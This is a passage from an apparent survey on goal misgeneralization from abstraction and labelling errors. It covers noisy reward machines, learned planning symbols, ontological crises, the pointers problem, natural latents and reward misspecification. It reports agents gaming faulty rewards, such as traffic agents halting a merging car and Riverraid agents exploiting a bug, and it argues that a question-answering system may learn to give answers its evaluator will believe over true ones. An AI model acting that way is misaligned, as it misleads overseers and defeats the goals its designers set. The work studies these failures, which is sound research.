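| Naive | Digs up pyrite and delivers it | Reverses through red lights | Does the chores |
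| Independent updating | Digs in the same cells repeatedly | Waits for green | Stays out of the kitchen |
| Temporal modelling | Digs in several cells | Waits for green | Does the chores |

In a fourth task, a robot car had to touch a pillar of a named colour, and all three methods learned to do it. Their labels were least certain when the car was near the distance that counts as touching, but the car could avoid this problem by driving closer. An agent can sometimes make up for poor labels by seeking out situations where the labels are clear.

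The learning curves, which average eight runs, fit this pattern. Agents that used temporal modelling learned about as fast as agents that had the true labels, and finished with similar rewards on every task. The other two methods' results varied by task.

More data would not have solved the problem. For Traffic Light and Kitchen, Li and colleagues kept training the labelling models on the agent's current experience, so the models had almost unlimited data and faced no distribution shift. The failures therefore don't fit the usual definition of goal misgeneralization, which requires a new situation. To an observer, the cleaner seems incompetent, whereas the driver fetches its package efficiently but breaks one rule of its task.

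The paper proves that when part of the environment is hidden, the first two methods can fail even with a perfect model of label probabilities. Suppose a coin flip decides whether a proposition is true or false for a whole episode, and the machine advances if it is true. At first the agent has no evidence about the flip, so its belief that the machine has advanced should be 0.5. Then it sees proof that the proposition is false. The belief should drop to 0, but independent updating can't lower it because the machine has no transition back. The Naive method can't represent a belief of 0.5 at all.

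Temporal modelling needs a model trained for one particular machine, with the machine's true states as training data, and some transitions may be too rare to learn. A general vision-language model is easier to obtain. Li and colleagues asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, for the colour of the cell under the agent in Traffic Light, and its labels worked nearly as well as those of a network trained on the task. But such a model labels single propositions, so a designer who uses its labels directly is limited to the Naive method and independent updating, the two methods with which agents ran the red light and left the kitchen dirty.

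### Learning the task description from noisy sensors

Li and colleagues' agents received a correct reward machine. Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, remove that help too. Their agent has to work out the machine from experience while its sensors make mistakes. The method, Prob-IRM, extends *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (Parać, Nodari and colleagues, 2024), which covered only grid worlds. It repeats four steps:

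1. The agent acts, and its sensors give a probability for each proposition at each step.
2. The program samples several definite histories from those probabilities. Each sample is one account of what may have happened.
3. A logic-learning program searches for the machine with the lowest score. The score adds the machine's length to a penalty for each sampled history that the machine fails to explain.
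4. The agent trains with the new machine, using independent belief updating to track its state. If the machine's predictions about how episodes end become too poor, the program learns another.

The sensors are less informative than their accuracy suggests. Suppose an office has 108 cells, two of which have coffee machines, and a coffee sensor is right 99% of the time whether or not coffee is present. When the sensor fires, the probability of coffee is only 65%, because false alarms from the other 106 cells are about half as common as true detections.

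Prob-IRM also has the fault from the mining example. If the agent stays in that cell for two more steps and the sensor keeps firing, the agent's belief that it has coffee rises from 0.65 to 0.88 and then to 0.96, although it has learned nothing new. Parac and colleagues acknowledge this and report that it made little practical difference in their experiments. Temporal modelling would avoid the fault but needs true labels in training, which their agent doesn't have.

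The agent in Prob-IRM doesn't train on the true reward. Its reward is calculated from its own beliefs, so a step earns reward when it raises the probability the agent assigns to the machine having reached its success state. The only ground-truth signals from the environment are whether an episode has ended and whether it ended in success. Prob-IRM uses these signals to correct the machine, which gives some protection against an agent that raises this probability without succeeding.

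The tests used three delivery or visiting tasks in the office and three tasks in which the agent must touch moving coloured balls in a given order. In the main experiments, only the sensor for the first required event (in one task, the first two) could be noisy, with a confidence of 100%, 90% or 80%. Prob-IRM did about as well as an agent with a handwritten machine except on the longest office task at 80%, where one difficult set of maps lowered the average. An older method that learns machines without allowing for noise usually did well with perfect sensors but much worse with noisy ones.

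At 80% confidence, agents learned to visit up to three places in order, did somewhat worse with four and failed badly with five. If each detection is right 80% of the time, a record of three events is entirely correct about half the time and a record of five only about a third of the time, so the learner has too few entirely correct examples of longer tasks.

Two of the tests show that an agent needs more than a correct machine to perform as well as possible. In one, Parac and colleagues replaced the simulated sensors with simple trained classifiers. The classifiers averaged 0.94 for coffee, 0.72 for the office and 0.59 for the decorations that the agent had to avoid, where 1 is perfect. The agent with the correct handwritten machine fell short of the best performance, and Prob-IRM did only slightly worse than that agent.

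In the other, all the relevant sensors were noisy, and the learned machine did better than the correct one. With the correct machine, each step added a small false probability that the agent had already fetched and delivered the coffee. Over a long episode, these could add up until the program marked the task as complete and ended the episode early. The learned machine accumulated that probability more slowly.

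### Machines that leave out part of the task

A preference for short machines can change the goal. Suppose the task is to fetch coffee and then go to the office, and the only way into the office leads past the coffee machine. Every successful history includes both events, but "reach the office" fits them all with one fewer arrow. Parac and colleagues point out that Prob-IRM, like other methods that look for small machines, would learn the shorter version. This does no harm while the layout stays the same. If the office later gets a second door, an agent with this machine can walk in without coffee, and its machine will count the task as complete. The agent in the coin corridor had a similar fault, but here a person could read the machine and add the missing step.

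Their second example is a task that the agent can complete by visiting either A or B. Suppose an extra arrow carries a penalty of 6, and the penalties for unexplained histories total 10, shared out by frequency. After one success at A and one at B, the penalty is 5 for ignoring B and 6 for including it, so the learner keeps a machine in which only A counts. As the agent collects more successes at B, the penalty for ignoring B grows, and the learner switches to a machine in which only B counts. It could in theory alternate forever, but Parac and colleagues consider this unlikely because the number of new successes needed for each switch grows so fast. Higher penalties for unexplained histories would make the learner include both places, at the risk of fitting its machine to sensor errors.

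### Planners that choose their own symbols

In all these experiments, people chose the propositions. Many robot planners now learn them as well. In bilevel planning, a symbolic planner finds a sequence of abstract actions, and a lower level then works out the exact movements. The symbols are predicates, which are propositions with slots for objects, such as "x is on y". Operators describe the abstract actions by listing what must be true before each action and what the action changes.

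A planner needs enough predicates to tell useful situations apart. *Unifying Deep Predicate Invention with Pre-trained Foundation Models* (2025) warns that a poor set, such as one with only the predicates used in the goal and those for facts that never change, can make planning computationally intractable. But every extra predicate enlarges the search, so the learner has to choose which ones to include.

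*ExoPredicator* (2025) chooses its concepts in two stages. A vision-language model proposes concepts that might be useful, based on a record of the robot's experience. The program then picks the subset with the best planning score. A subset scores well if it lets the planner use little computation to find plans similar to successful demonstrations.

Like the coin's position in the corridor, a fact that never varied in the demonstrations does not improve this score. If the depot's shelf always had room, the program would probably drop a predicate for "shelf full", and the planner would later send the robot to a full shelf.

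If the designers supply the goal's predicates, leaving out an intermediate one usually leads to a failed plan or a hopeless search. But if the program invents all the predicates, the goal itself may lose a distinction it needs. For example, if no predicate separates the top shelf from the bottom one, "fragile packages on the top shelf" becomes "fragile packages on a shelf", and a plan that puts them all on the bottom shelf satisfies the altered goal.

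### How often plans over learned symbols fail

*Bilevel Planning with Learned Symbolic Abstractions from Interaction Data* (Dogangun, Kilic and colleagues, 2026) measured failures in a system that learns its symbols without human labels. A simulated robot arm picked up and placed blocks at random 160,000 times. A neural network learned to predict how each action would move the blocks. The outputs of its narrow middle layer had to be close to 0 or 1, and they became the symbols, some describing single objects and others describing pairs.

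Arrangements described by the same symbols can respond differently to the same action. The planner's deterministic version assumes that the most common outcome always happens. The probabilistic version records how often each outcome occurred. It then samples 100 versions of the rules, plans with each one, and prefers the plan that comes up most often.

The researchers created each goal by carrying out one to five random actions. A plan succeeded if the blocks finished within 5 cm of their goal positions. The table shows the percentage of problems solved, averaged over scenes with two, three and four blocks. The two right-hand columns show results for the full system, which also checks its plans, on a separate, smaller set of problems.

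| Actions used to create the goal | Deterministic symbols | Probabilistic symbols | Full system | Full system with replanning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62.4 | 71.7 | – | – |
| 2 | 44.6 | 54.9 | 82 | 91 |
| 3 | 33.6 | 43.9 | 74 | 85 |
| 4 | 27.6 | 35.7 | 67 | 80 |
| 5 | 22.3 | 28.9 | 60 | 72 |

With symbols alone, the planner failed on more than a quarter of the one-action problems and more than two thirds of the five-action ones. Dogangun and colleagues attribute the remaining symbolic failures mainly to gaps in the random experience, which left some necessary transitions without an operator.

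The full system uses a second network that doesn't have to produce symbols and therefore predicts movements more accurately, with an average error of 2.0 cm instead of 3.3 cm. The system simulates each symbolic plan with this network and accepts the plan only if it predicts that the blocks will end within 7 cm of the goal. Of the plans that passed this check, 94.2% succeeded, and of those that did not, 90.9% failed. In one illustrated problem, the most common plan would have placed a pink block out of line. The system predicted this, rejected the plan, and succeeded with the next one. If no plan passes, the system searches over exact positions instead, which takes much longer.

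This check works because the goal is an arrangement of blocks in space, so the system can compare predicted positions with it directly, without using the symbols. If the designers had stated the goal only in learned symbols, the system would have had to convert the predicted positions back into symbols to check them, and any arrangement with the same symbols as the goal would have passed.

### When every abstract plan can be carried out

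Researchers on bilevel planning often assume the downward refinement property, meaning that any solution to the abstract problem can be refined into a solution to the real one. Chen, Hofmann and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Bilevel Policies over Symbolic World Models for Long-Horizon Planning*, extend this property to actions with uncertain outcomes. In their version, every abstract policy that reaches the abstract goal must have a corresponding detailed policy that reaches the real goal. Each step of the detailed policy must either leave the abstract state unchanged or move it to one that the abstract policy allows.

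The condition rules out the plan through the shut warehouse door, because no detailed policy can carry it out. But it doesn't rule out delivery to the wrong place. If the labelling function confuses the depot with the loading bay, as the faulty encoder did, the condition holds because every abstract plan can still become a real delivery to the depot. The condition guarantees only that a correct way of carrying out the plan exists, and the agent may choose a different way.

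Chen and colleagues reduce this risk by learning the detailed policy from demonstrations, which presumably end in the right place. Their system, BISON, is given its predicates and labelling function and learns general rules from 200 demonstrations with three objects. On eight simulated robot tasks with one to ten objects, it succeeded 79% of the time on average. They report that the failures often occurred when the detailed policy met situations unlike those in the demonstrations. Because the researchers supplied the labelling function, the experiments provide little evidence about what happens when the labels are wrong.

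### From a request to a formal goal

Most people would rather tell a robot what they want than write a formula. A language model can translate the request into a formal goal, often in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), and pass it to a conventional planner. The planner is reliable, so errors are most likely to occur in the translation.

Suppose a manager says, "Put the two parcels from the storeroom on the top shelf of the depot." The language model writes the goal as "parcel 1 at depot and parcel 2 at depot". This is valid PDDL, and the planner quickly finds the shortest plan, which leaves both parcels on the floor. Nothing in the planner's output points to a mistake, because running the planner tests only whether a formal goal can be achieved, not whether it matches what the person asked for.

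Checking the meaning automatically is harder than comparing text, because two correct translations may list the parcels in different orders, or one may leave out a fact that follows from the others. Planetarium, a benchmark that Zuo and colleagues published in 2024, turns each planning problem into a graph of objects and relations, adds the facts that the goal implies, and tests whether the model's graph matches the correct one. On this benchmark, about 94% of the problems that GPT-4o wrote were solvable, but only about 25% had the right meaning. Language models have improved a great deal since then, so these figures are a poor guide to current systems, but they show how far a test of solvability alone can overstate a translator's accuracy.

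Planetarium's test requires a correct answer for comparison, which a new request doesn't have. The manager can read the formal goal before the robot starts, an advantage over a goal stored as a point in a latent space, and would probably notice that it doesn't mention a shelf. But reading the goal won't reveal a fault in the labels. If the goal is to put the parcels on the top shelf and the robot's classifier also counts the middle shelf as the top one, the manager will approve a correct goal and may still find the parcels on the wrong shelf.

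## When the goal's terms do not match the agent's concepts

A manager who approves the goal "package at depot" assumes that the robot's model contains concepts that match "package" and "depot". This may stop being true if the robot keeps learning, because it can replace the model in which its designers wrote the goal.

### An agent that replaces its model

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) calls this mismatch an ontological crisis. An ontology here is the set of states and objects that a model contains. In one of the paper's examples, an agent that learned classical physics has to keep a region at a certain temperature, which its model defines by the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts a quantum model, in which atoms are neither fundamental nor clearly defined. Its utility function assigns numbers only to the states of the old model, so the agent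 cannot compare plans until it translates the function to the new one.

Designers could avoid the crisis by defining utility on sensor readings, which keep their meaning whatever model the agent uses. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because people build agents to change the world, and sensor readings are only a proxy for that change. The agent may learn to manipulate the readings.

His own procedure applies to models with a finite number of hidden states. After each action, the model moves to a new hidden state with a probability that depends on the action and the previous state, and the new state produces a sensor reading. To carry a utility function from an old model to a new one, the agent takes these steps:

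1. It starts with a guess at a map $\phi$, which gives each new state a probability distribution over old states, and at a second map that goes back from old states to new ones.
2. It tests how well the old model can replace the new one. It translates a new state into old states, lets the old model predict the result of an action, translates the prediction back, and compares it with the new model's own prediction. It also compares the predicted sensor readings.
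3. It runs the same test in the other direction.
4. It adjusts both maps to make the total disagreement as small as possible.
5. It gives each new state $s$ the average utility of the old states $u$ that correspond to it:

$$U_{\text{new}}(s)=\sum_{u}\phi(u\mid s)\,U_{\text{old}}(u).$$

De Blanc tried this with an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells. The agent can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere in between, and its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells. In the best of ten runs, the program matched each end of the new corridor with the same end of the old one, the new second cell with the old second, and the new fourth with the old third. It divided the new middle cell about equally between the old second and third cells. The new utility is therefore 1 at the right end and 0 everywhere else,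 which is what most people would expect.

Other goals have less obvious translations. Suppose the agent's goal had been to stand in the third cell of the old corridor, two steps from the left end and one step from the right. In the longer corridor, the third cell is still two steps from the left end, but the fourth is now the one that is one step from the right. The same map gives the fourth cell a utility of 1 and the third about 0.5, so the agent would choose the fourth. Whether that is correct depends on why the designers chose the third cell, and neither model contains that reason.

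De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc. It requires both models to use the same actions and sensor readings, and it takes too much computation for large models. Even in the corridor, the search sometimes stopped at poor maps that no small adjustment could improve. He leaves continuous models, new sensors and time steps of different lengths to others, and suggests studying how people reinterpret their own values when their picture of the world changes.

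### Splitting "at the depot"

A hierarchical agent faces a small version of this crisis whenever it refines its abstraction while running, as Rosas's adaptive method does. One example is the warehouse robot that could not tell whether it was carrying a package. It still values "at the depot" at 0.9, although orders have become scarce and it now arrives with a package only 10% of the time. Restocking shelves would earn it 0.5 a trip.

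Now the robot splits "at the depot" into "at the depot loaded" and "at the depot empty". It needs a utility for each and has at least three ways to choose them. It could copy the old utility to both. It could give both the average reward from its recent arrivals, which its log lists only as "at the depot". Or it could ask the designers.

| Method | Utility when loaded | Utility when empty | Resulting plan | True reward per trip |
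|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | 0.9 | 0.9 | Always drive to the depot | 0.1 |
| Average recent rewards | 0.1 | 0.1 | Always restock, even with a package on board | 0.5 |
| Ask the designers | 1 | 0 | Deliver when loaded, restock when empty | 0.55 |

The robot's better abstraction lets it tell a loaded arrival from an empty one, but with copying or averaging, its goal does not distinguish between them, so the robot gains nothing from the improvement.

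If $\phi$ maps both new states to "at the depot", De Blanc's procedure copies the old state's value to both. It would do better if $\phi$ mapped the empty arrival to an old state with no value, but that would be a coincidence, because the procedure chooses $\phi$ by comparing what follows from each state and what the sensors detect there.

A robot that still receives the true reward can solve the problem without help, because after a few more trips it will have learned that loaded arrivals earn 1 and empty ones earn 0. The choice of method matters when training is over and the robot plans with a stored utility, or when even one wrong trip is unacceptable. It also matters for every subgoal and stopping rule that refers to the old state.

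Asking takes up people's time, so a robot should ask only when the possible answers lead to different plans. If the robot had nothing else to do, for example, all three methods would let it drive to the depot, and it would not need to ask yet. The robot must also be able to describe the split. "At the depot, empty" is easy to understand, but a split in a learned latent space may separate two groups of states that nobody has words for.

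### Values that depend on a person's model

Wentworth (2020) argues in *The Pointers Problem* that such mismatches between people and AI systems are a central obstacle to making AI pursue what people want. People care about friends, trees and the happiness of strangers. These are latent variables in a person's model of the world, which the person infers from the senses instead of observing directly. People also care about the real state of these things, since they want others to be happy and not just to look happy. Yet some of the variables may match nothing in reality, as when a person values the happiness of ghosts.

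If an AI system tries to help a person by planning with that person's model, its plans inherit the model's mistakes. If it plans with a better model of its own, that model may not contain the variables the person cares about. The pointers problem is to find what, if anything, in the world or in another model corresponds to the variables in a person's model, and to define "corresponds" precisely enough to use in an AI system's objective.

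The problem remains when the agent learns its goal from feedback. Wentworth imagines an AI system that shows someone pictures from possible worlds and learns from how the person ranks them. If none of the pictures from one world show its mass killings, the person cannot rank that world lower because of them, and the system may learn only to prefer killings that stay out of the news. Ranking actions instead would require the person to predict what each action would do. Some actions would not fit the person's model of the world, just as genetic engineering would not have fitted a premodern person's. Learning from people's behavior would miss some of their values, because their choices do not show how much they value the happiness of those they can never affect.

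The warehouse example shows a mild version of this problem. To the manager, "delivered" may imply that the customer can use what is in the package. A robot that models only positions cannot represent this requirement, however clearly the manager explains it.

### Objections to the pointers problem

A review published with *The Pointers Problem* calls the problem important but not very new. De Blanc had already described nearly the same problem, but for a single agent that changes its model rather than for a person and an AI system with different models.

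The review's main criticism is that people learn, so they are better described as starting with beliefs about many possible models than as having one fixed, mistaken model. The reviewer proposes defining the reward once, on a coarse core model that never changes. Every more detailed hypothesis about the world then includes a map $\iota$ from its own states to the core's states, and the reward in state $s$ is $r(\iota(s))$. This resembles de Blanc's formula, except that each hypothesis includes its map from the start, so the agent never has to construct one in a crisis.

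The proposal works only if the core contains every distinction that matters. If the robot's core has only one state for the depot, the robot will always get the same reward whether it arrives loaded or empty. The reviewer also does not say what such an agent can be sure of learning when two hypotheses predict the same observations.

Following Abram Demski, who had also researched the problem, the reviewer adds that the AI system should adopt the person's initial beliefs as well as their values. Otherwise its plans might not be rational from the person's point of view. The system could still do better than the person, because it could have better sensors, more computing power and actions the person can't take.

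Today's language models understand much of what people mean by their words, so matching a goal's terms to an agent's concepts is much less of an obstacle than it seemed in 2020. But a system can understand a concept without pursuing it. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* argues that a system must connect its own goals to its representation of the concept, not merely keep track of what humans mean by it. The system's concept may also differ from a person's even when the two agree on ordinary cases. For example, a robot and a manager might agree about every delivery so far but disagree about a parcel left out in the rain.

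### When two models must share a concept

Wentworth and Lorell (2025) prove a result in *Natural Latents* that partly answers the pointers problem. They consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observables, $X_1$ and $X_2$, but may explain them with different latent variables. They ask when Alice can be certain that her latent variable is a function of Bob's, whichever one he uses.

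Suppose all packages are identical, $X_1$ is the reading of a weight sensor in the robot's gripper, and $X_2$ is a camera image of the gripper. Alice is the manager, and her variable $\Lambda$ is whether the robot is loaded. This variable is a "natural latent" if it meets two conditions:

- Mediation: given $\Lambda$, the two observations are independent. Once Alice knows that the robot is loaded, small variations in the weight reading provide no further information about the image.
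- Redundancy: either observation alone is enough to determine $\Lambda$.

Bob is the robot. The theorem shows that if his variable also satisfies mediation, it determines Alice's. In the example, the reading and the image are correlated because both reveal whether the robot is loaded. Bob's variable has to account for the whole correlation, so it must include whether the robot is loaded, and it may include other facts too. If Bob's variable also satisfies redundancy, each variable determines the other.

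No condition weaker than redundancy would give Alice this guarantee. Bob could use the weight reading, $X_1$, as his variable, because $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent given $X_1$. He could use the image, $X_2$, for the same reason. For the guarantee to hold in both cases, Alice's variable must be a function of each observation alone, which is the redundancy condition.

The theorem also allows for small errors. In one of Wentworth and Lorell's examples, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then flips it another 1,000 times. The second batch nearly always has the same majority as the first, so knowing the second majority leaves an average of only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin flip. The theorem guarantees that knowing the coin's bias would leave at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty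 about the first majority.

An exact natural latent exists only if the two observations each reveal the same fact with certainty and are independent once that fact is known. The temperature of a gas comes close, because any sizeable part of the gas reveals it and distant parts are almost independent once it is known. According to *Why Care About Natural Latents?*, everyday concepts such as cars and trees probably need more complicated structures made from several such variables. Wentworth and Lorell also leave open how two agents would work out which words refer to which variables.

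A looser type of natural latent, which the observations need not fully determine, gives weaker guarantees of translation. The online version of *Natural Latents* originally reported a proof that wherever an approximate natural latent of the looser type exists, one of the stricter type does too, but an update withdrew the proof because of a fatal flaw, and the question remains open. The theorem about the stricter type doesn't depend on that proof, but it may apply to fewer cases than the researchers had hoped.

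For hierarchical agents, the assumption about Bob is the greatest limitation. A robot whose abstract state is just "at the depot" does not satisfy mediation, because knowing that state leaves the weight reading and the image correlated. The theorem therefore guarantees nothing about a robot that has dropped the distinction. An agent that models only rewards or values does not need to explain its sensor readings.

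Agreement on predictions also covers only the situations being predicted. In training, the coin always lay in cell 5 of the coin corridor, so its position was a constant. Even a model that doesn't represent the coin determines a constant, so Alice's guarantee would hold in training but be useless once the coin moved. Even when Bob's variable does contain Alice's, the theorem does not guarantee that Bob's goal depends on Alice's variable.

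### Goals that training cannot tell apart

Training can leave the goal undetermined even if the agent and its designers share every concept. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* calls this goal–environment ambiguity. Let $U$ be the training objective, $\tilde U$ some other goal, and $\mathcal S$ the set of distributions that the designers use in training. Three definitions lead to the result:

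- The training environment is ambiguous between $U$ and $\tilde U$ if the two goals have exactly the same optimal policies under every distribution in $\mathcal S$.
- $\tilde U$ substantially diverges from $U$ if, under some distribution, every policy that is optimal for $\tilde U$ is very poor for $U$.
- An agent's goal misgeneralizes if the agent is optimal for $U$ in training but, under new distributions, is optimal for $\tilde U$ and very poor for $U$.

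The coin corridor fits all three definitions. While the coin is always in cell 5, "reach the coin" and "reach cell 5" have the same optimal policies. If the coin is in cell 1, an agent that heads for cell 5 gets no reward. The third definition refers only to behaviour, so it covers this agent even though the agent's abstraction does not represent the coin.

The paper proves that if a training method may return any agent that is optimal in training, and the environment is ambiguous between $U$ and a substantially divergent $\tilde U$, then the method may return an agent whose goal misgeneralizes. The proof uses an agent that acts optimally for $\tilde U$ under every distribution. Because of the ambiguity, this agent is also optimal for $U$ in training, so the method may return it. It then does very badly by the standard of $U$ under the distribution where the goals diverge.

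The theorem relies heavily on the assumption that the training method may return any optimal agent. Real training methods favour some solutions over others, and the theorem does not give the probability of the bad one. Designers could also base feedback on more than behaviour, for example by using interpretability methods, which examine a network's internal workings. The paper suggests this as a research direction but does not test it.

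A few training levels with the coin elsewhere are enough to remove exact ambiguity. But according to Abdel Sadek and colleagues' condition, training that allows slightly suboptimal policies may still permit an agent with the wrong goal.

The paper assumes that the agent's model and the real environment have the same variables, so it doesn't cover the mismatches that de Blanc and Wentworth describe. A coarse abstraction can add to the ambiguity. During the robot's training period, 90% of arrivals were loaded. Two possible goals are "arrive loaded" and "arrive at all", each worth 1. A robot that knows when it is empty should then restock under the first goal and drive to the depot under the second, so the environment is not ambiguous. But a robot that can't tell whether it is loaded must choose one destination for both cases, and the depot is a better choice than restocking under either goal.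 The two goals are therefore indistinguishable among the policies available to that robot, even though the training trips contained the evidence to separate them. When orders become scarce, the two goals favour different destinations.

The paper's main application is to AI systems that answer questions. Designers want a system that honestly reports what it believes, but they can reward only the answers that an evaluator judges correct. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training, "give the true answer" and "give the answer the evaluator will believe" have the same optimal policies. The two goals call for different answers later if the evaluator starts to make mistakes. For example, an engineer may correctly label every program in the training set as working or faulty, but miss subtler bugs in later programs. A system trained on those labels might then report what the engineer would conclude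 instead of what it has found.

A stronger result holds if the evaluator already makes predictable mistakes in training. In almost all environments where the answer affects only the reward, every agent that is optimal in training gives the evaluator's answer, even when it believes a different answer. The robot that misreads its propositions fails differently, because it acts on a false belief about its own progress.

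### Rewards written in the wrong terms

Sometimes the mismatch begins with the designers, who write the reward in terms that only roughly match what they want. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, call a reward ontologically misspecified if it uses different quantities from the true reward to capture the same concept. Their example is congestion, which a designer could measure by average commuting time or by average speed. They distinguish this from misweighting, where the reward uses the right quantities but gives them the wrong relative importance, and from errors of scope, where it measures them over too small an area or period.

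They wrote nine faulty rewards for four simulations: road traffic, the response to COVID, insulin dosing and the Atari game Riverraid. They trained neural networks of different sizes on each faulty reward and measured the true reward the networks earned.

| Type of error | Rewards tested | True reward fell as networks grew | Fell with a sudden change in behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misweighting | 4 | 1 | 1 |
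| Ontological | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Scope | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the traffic simulation, the agent controlled cars joining a busy road. The true reward included short commuting times, but the faulty one used average speed instead. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp, so traffic on the main road never had to slow down. Suppose one car stops and 20 others speed up from 25 to 27 metres per second as a result. The average speed of all 21 cars rises from 25 to 25.7, even though the stopped car never arrives.

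The reward in the COVID simulation ignored political cost. Agents with larger networks imposed restrictions earlier, before any visible signs of infection. This kept both hospital use and the average level of restrictions low, but would have been unpopular. In Riverraid, by contrast, the ontological error did no harm overall. The faulty reward was for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and agents with larger networks flew so well that their true score rose too. Some agents, however, exploited a bug that kept the plane still.

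Pan and colleagues also tested whether detectors could identify harmful policies by comparing them with a trusted one. A detector's score was the probability that it would rate a random harmful policy as more suspicious than a random acceptable one, so guessing scores 50%. On the ontological errors in traffic and COVID, detectors that averaged the differences between policies scored between 45% and 60%. A detector that used the range of the differences scored 71% on traffic and 88% on COVID.

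Nine handmade rewards are too few to show that ontological errors are worse than other kinds of error. The category is also rather loose, since leaving out political cost is the same as giving it a weight of zero, which could count as misweighting. All nine are cases of goal misspecification, because the agents did what their rewards encouraged. Even so, the traffic experiment shows how a poor choice of terms can escape notice. Rewarding speed produced acceptable driving in small networks, so a designer who tested only those would have had little reason to change the reward.

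## Whether abstraction error is a separate route to goal misgeneralization

The drivers in the traffic simulation failed because their reward was wrong, but in most of the earlier examples the reward was right and the agent failed because it had learned something wrong about the world. These failures could count as failures of capability, as ordinary goal misgeneralization that starts in the representation, or as a separate route to wrong goals that needs its own remedy. How they are classified affects how much a designer should worry. Langosco and colleagues argue that an incompetent agent can cause only accidents, whereas an agent that competently pursues a wrong goal can use its skills to reach arbitrarily bad states.

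### The case for capability failure

Langosco and colleagues write that an agent's capabilities roughly correspond to its understanding of the environment's dynamics, and its goals to its understanding of the reward function. An abstraction describes situations and the results of actions in them, so an error in it looks like a gap in capability. On this view, the agent in the coin corridor walks to the wrong cell because it can't detect the coin's position, not because of its goal.

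Theory gives this view some support. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* cites a proof by Richens and Everitt that an agent which acts optimally under every shift in its environment must have learned the environment's true causal dynamics, so an agent whose abstraction omits a cause of the reward can't act optimally under every shift. *General agents contain world models* (2025) reports a related experiment in which researchers recovered a world model from an agent's behaviour. As the agent learned to handle goals of greater depth $n$, the average error in the recovered model fell in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$.

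However, Richens and Everitt's proof takes the agent's goal as given. If the corridor agent's goal is "reach cell 5", it can pursue that goal perfectly with no information about coins. It therefore has every capability its apparent goal requires, though it lacks one that the intended goal requires. Calling this a capability failure is accurate, but it omits the fact that the agent competently walks to the wrong place.

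### The case for ordinary goal misgeneralization

The usual definitions of goal misgeneralization describe behaviour and don't specify which part of the agent causes the failure. The CoinRun agents had no planner, and their actor and critic learned different wrong goals. Langosco and colleagues count both errors as goal misgeneralization.

Langosco and colleagues also name two preconditions for goal misgeneralization. Training must be varied enough to teach robust skills, and some proxy must correlate with the intended goal in training but not later. The coin corridor meets both, at least on its small scale. They attribute the CoinRun failure to underspecification, meaning that the training levels did not fully determine how states map to rewards. Dropping the coin from its representation is just one way for a network to fill in that mapping.

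Representation errors of this kind even have a formal definition already. Suau calls a state representation $\Phi$ confounded by a policy $\pi$ if, for some state $s$ and action $a$,

$$R^{\pi}(\Phi(s),a)\neq R^{\pi}(\mathrm{do}(\Phi(s)),a).$$

The left side is the reward that the agent's experience associates with an abstract state. The right side covers every ground state with that label, including those the policy never visits. In Suau's key corridor, a well-trained agent almost always has the key when it reaches the last cell, so going for the door there seems to be worth nearly 1. The right side also includes arrivals without the key, which earn nothing. The definition doesn't involve planning, and the agents that Suau and colleagues tested in the icy maze had no planner.

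The remedy, varied training, also seems to be the same, but it requires a network that can still change what it represents. Moving the coin in 2% of training levels made the CoinRun failure much rarer. If varied training also works for planners, a separate category would add little. When the abstraction was held fixed, however, the corridor agent got only half of the best possible return, even with varied training.

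### The case for a separate route

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) uses the example of a planner to explain why capability and goal failures need different remedies. The planner predicts the results of its actions with a learned transition model and scores the predicted path with a learned reward model. Improving the transition model would probably make capability failures rarer. But if the reward model is systematically biased, a better transition model can make goal misgeneralization worse, because the planner pursues the wrong goal more competently.

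Suppose the warehouse robot's reward model wrongly scores the loading bay above the depot, and a poor transition model makes the robot lose its way on half its trips. Out of 100 packages, 50 end up in the loading bay. If engineers perfect the transition model, all 100 end up there.

Ngo and colleagues illustrate their account with an agent called PlaNet, which has three learned models. They say least about the representation, which turns observations into the latent states that the transition and reward models both use. The argument for a separate route starts from this shared dependence on the representation. Correcting a biased reward model makes the robot send the packages to the depot only if the representation distinguishes the depot from the loading bay. If it gives both places the same latent state, even the best reward model scores them equally.

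Training that targets goal misgeneralization has the same limit, because the guarantee that Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove for minimax regret is looser by the amount of regret that no fixed policy could avoid. Suppose the agent starts in cell 3 of the corridor and the coin lies at one end or the other. With $\gamma = 0.9$, an agent that can see the coin earns 0.9. A memoryless agent that sees only its own cell and treats the two ends alike can earn at most about 0.53 on average, by occasionally turning back at random. A regret of about 0.37 remains, whichever levels the trainers choose.

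The claim that correcting the reward does not fix the failure is not enough to make abstraction error a separate route, because ordinary goal misgeneralization also occurs under a correct training reward. The distinctive claim is that, as long as the agent's abstraction stays fixed, even informative experience scored with the correct reward does not fix the failure.

The case for a separate route depends on the abstraction staying fixed. When a network is trained as a whole, the reward can reshape its features, so abstraction error is no longer separate from the ordinary route. In many hybrid agents, the reward can't change the abstraction. Caselli and colleagues, for example, froze the low-level world model and trained only the parts above it, and Chen and colleagues supplied their planner's predicates and labelling function in advance.

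### Replacing one part at a time

An experiment could test these positions on any given agent that fails. The experimenter would replace one part of the agent (the reward, the abstraction, the subgoals or the labels) with a true version, leave the others unchanged, and check whether the agent now does what its designers intended. True versions are often available in a simulator, because it tracks the real state.

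Two rules keep the comparison fair. The true reward must be the same function in every episode, because resetting it each time would put information about the coin's position into the reward. A part that was already correct when the agent failed counts as having been replaced without fixing the failure.

The table applies the test to four cases from earlier sections. "E" marks answers supported by an experiment, and "R" marks those based on reasoning.

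| Case | True reward | True abstraction | True subgoals | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin corridor | No (R) | Not by itself (R) | Yes (R) | No such part |
| Unreachable targets | No (E) | Yes (R) | Partly (E) | No (E) |
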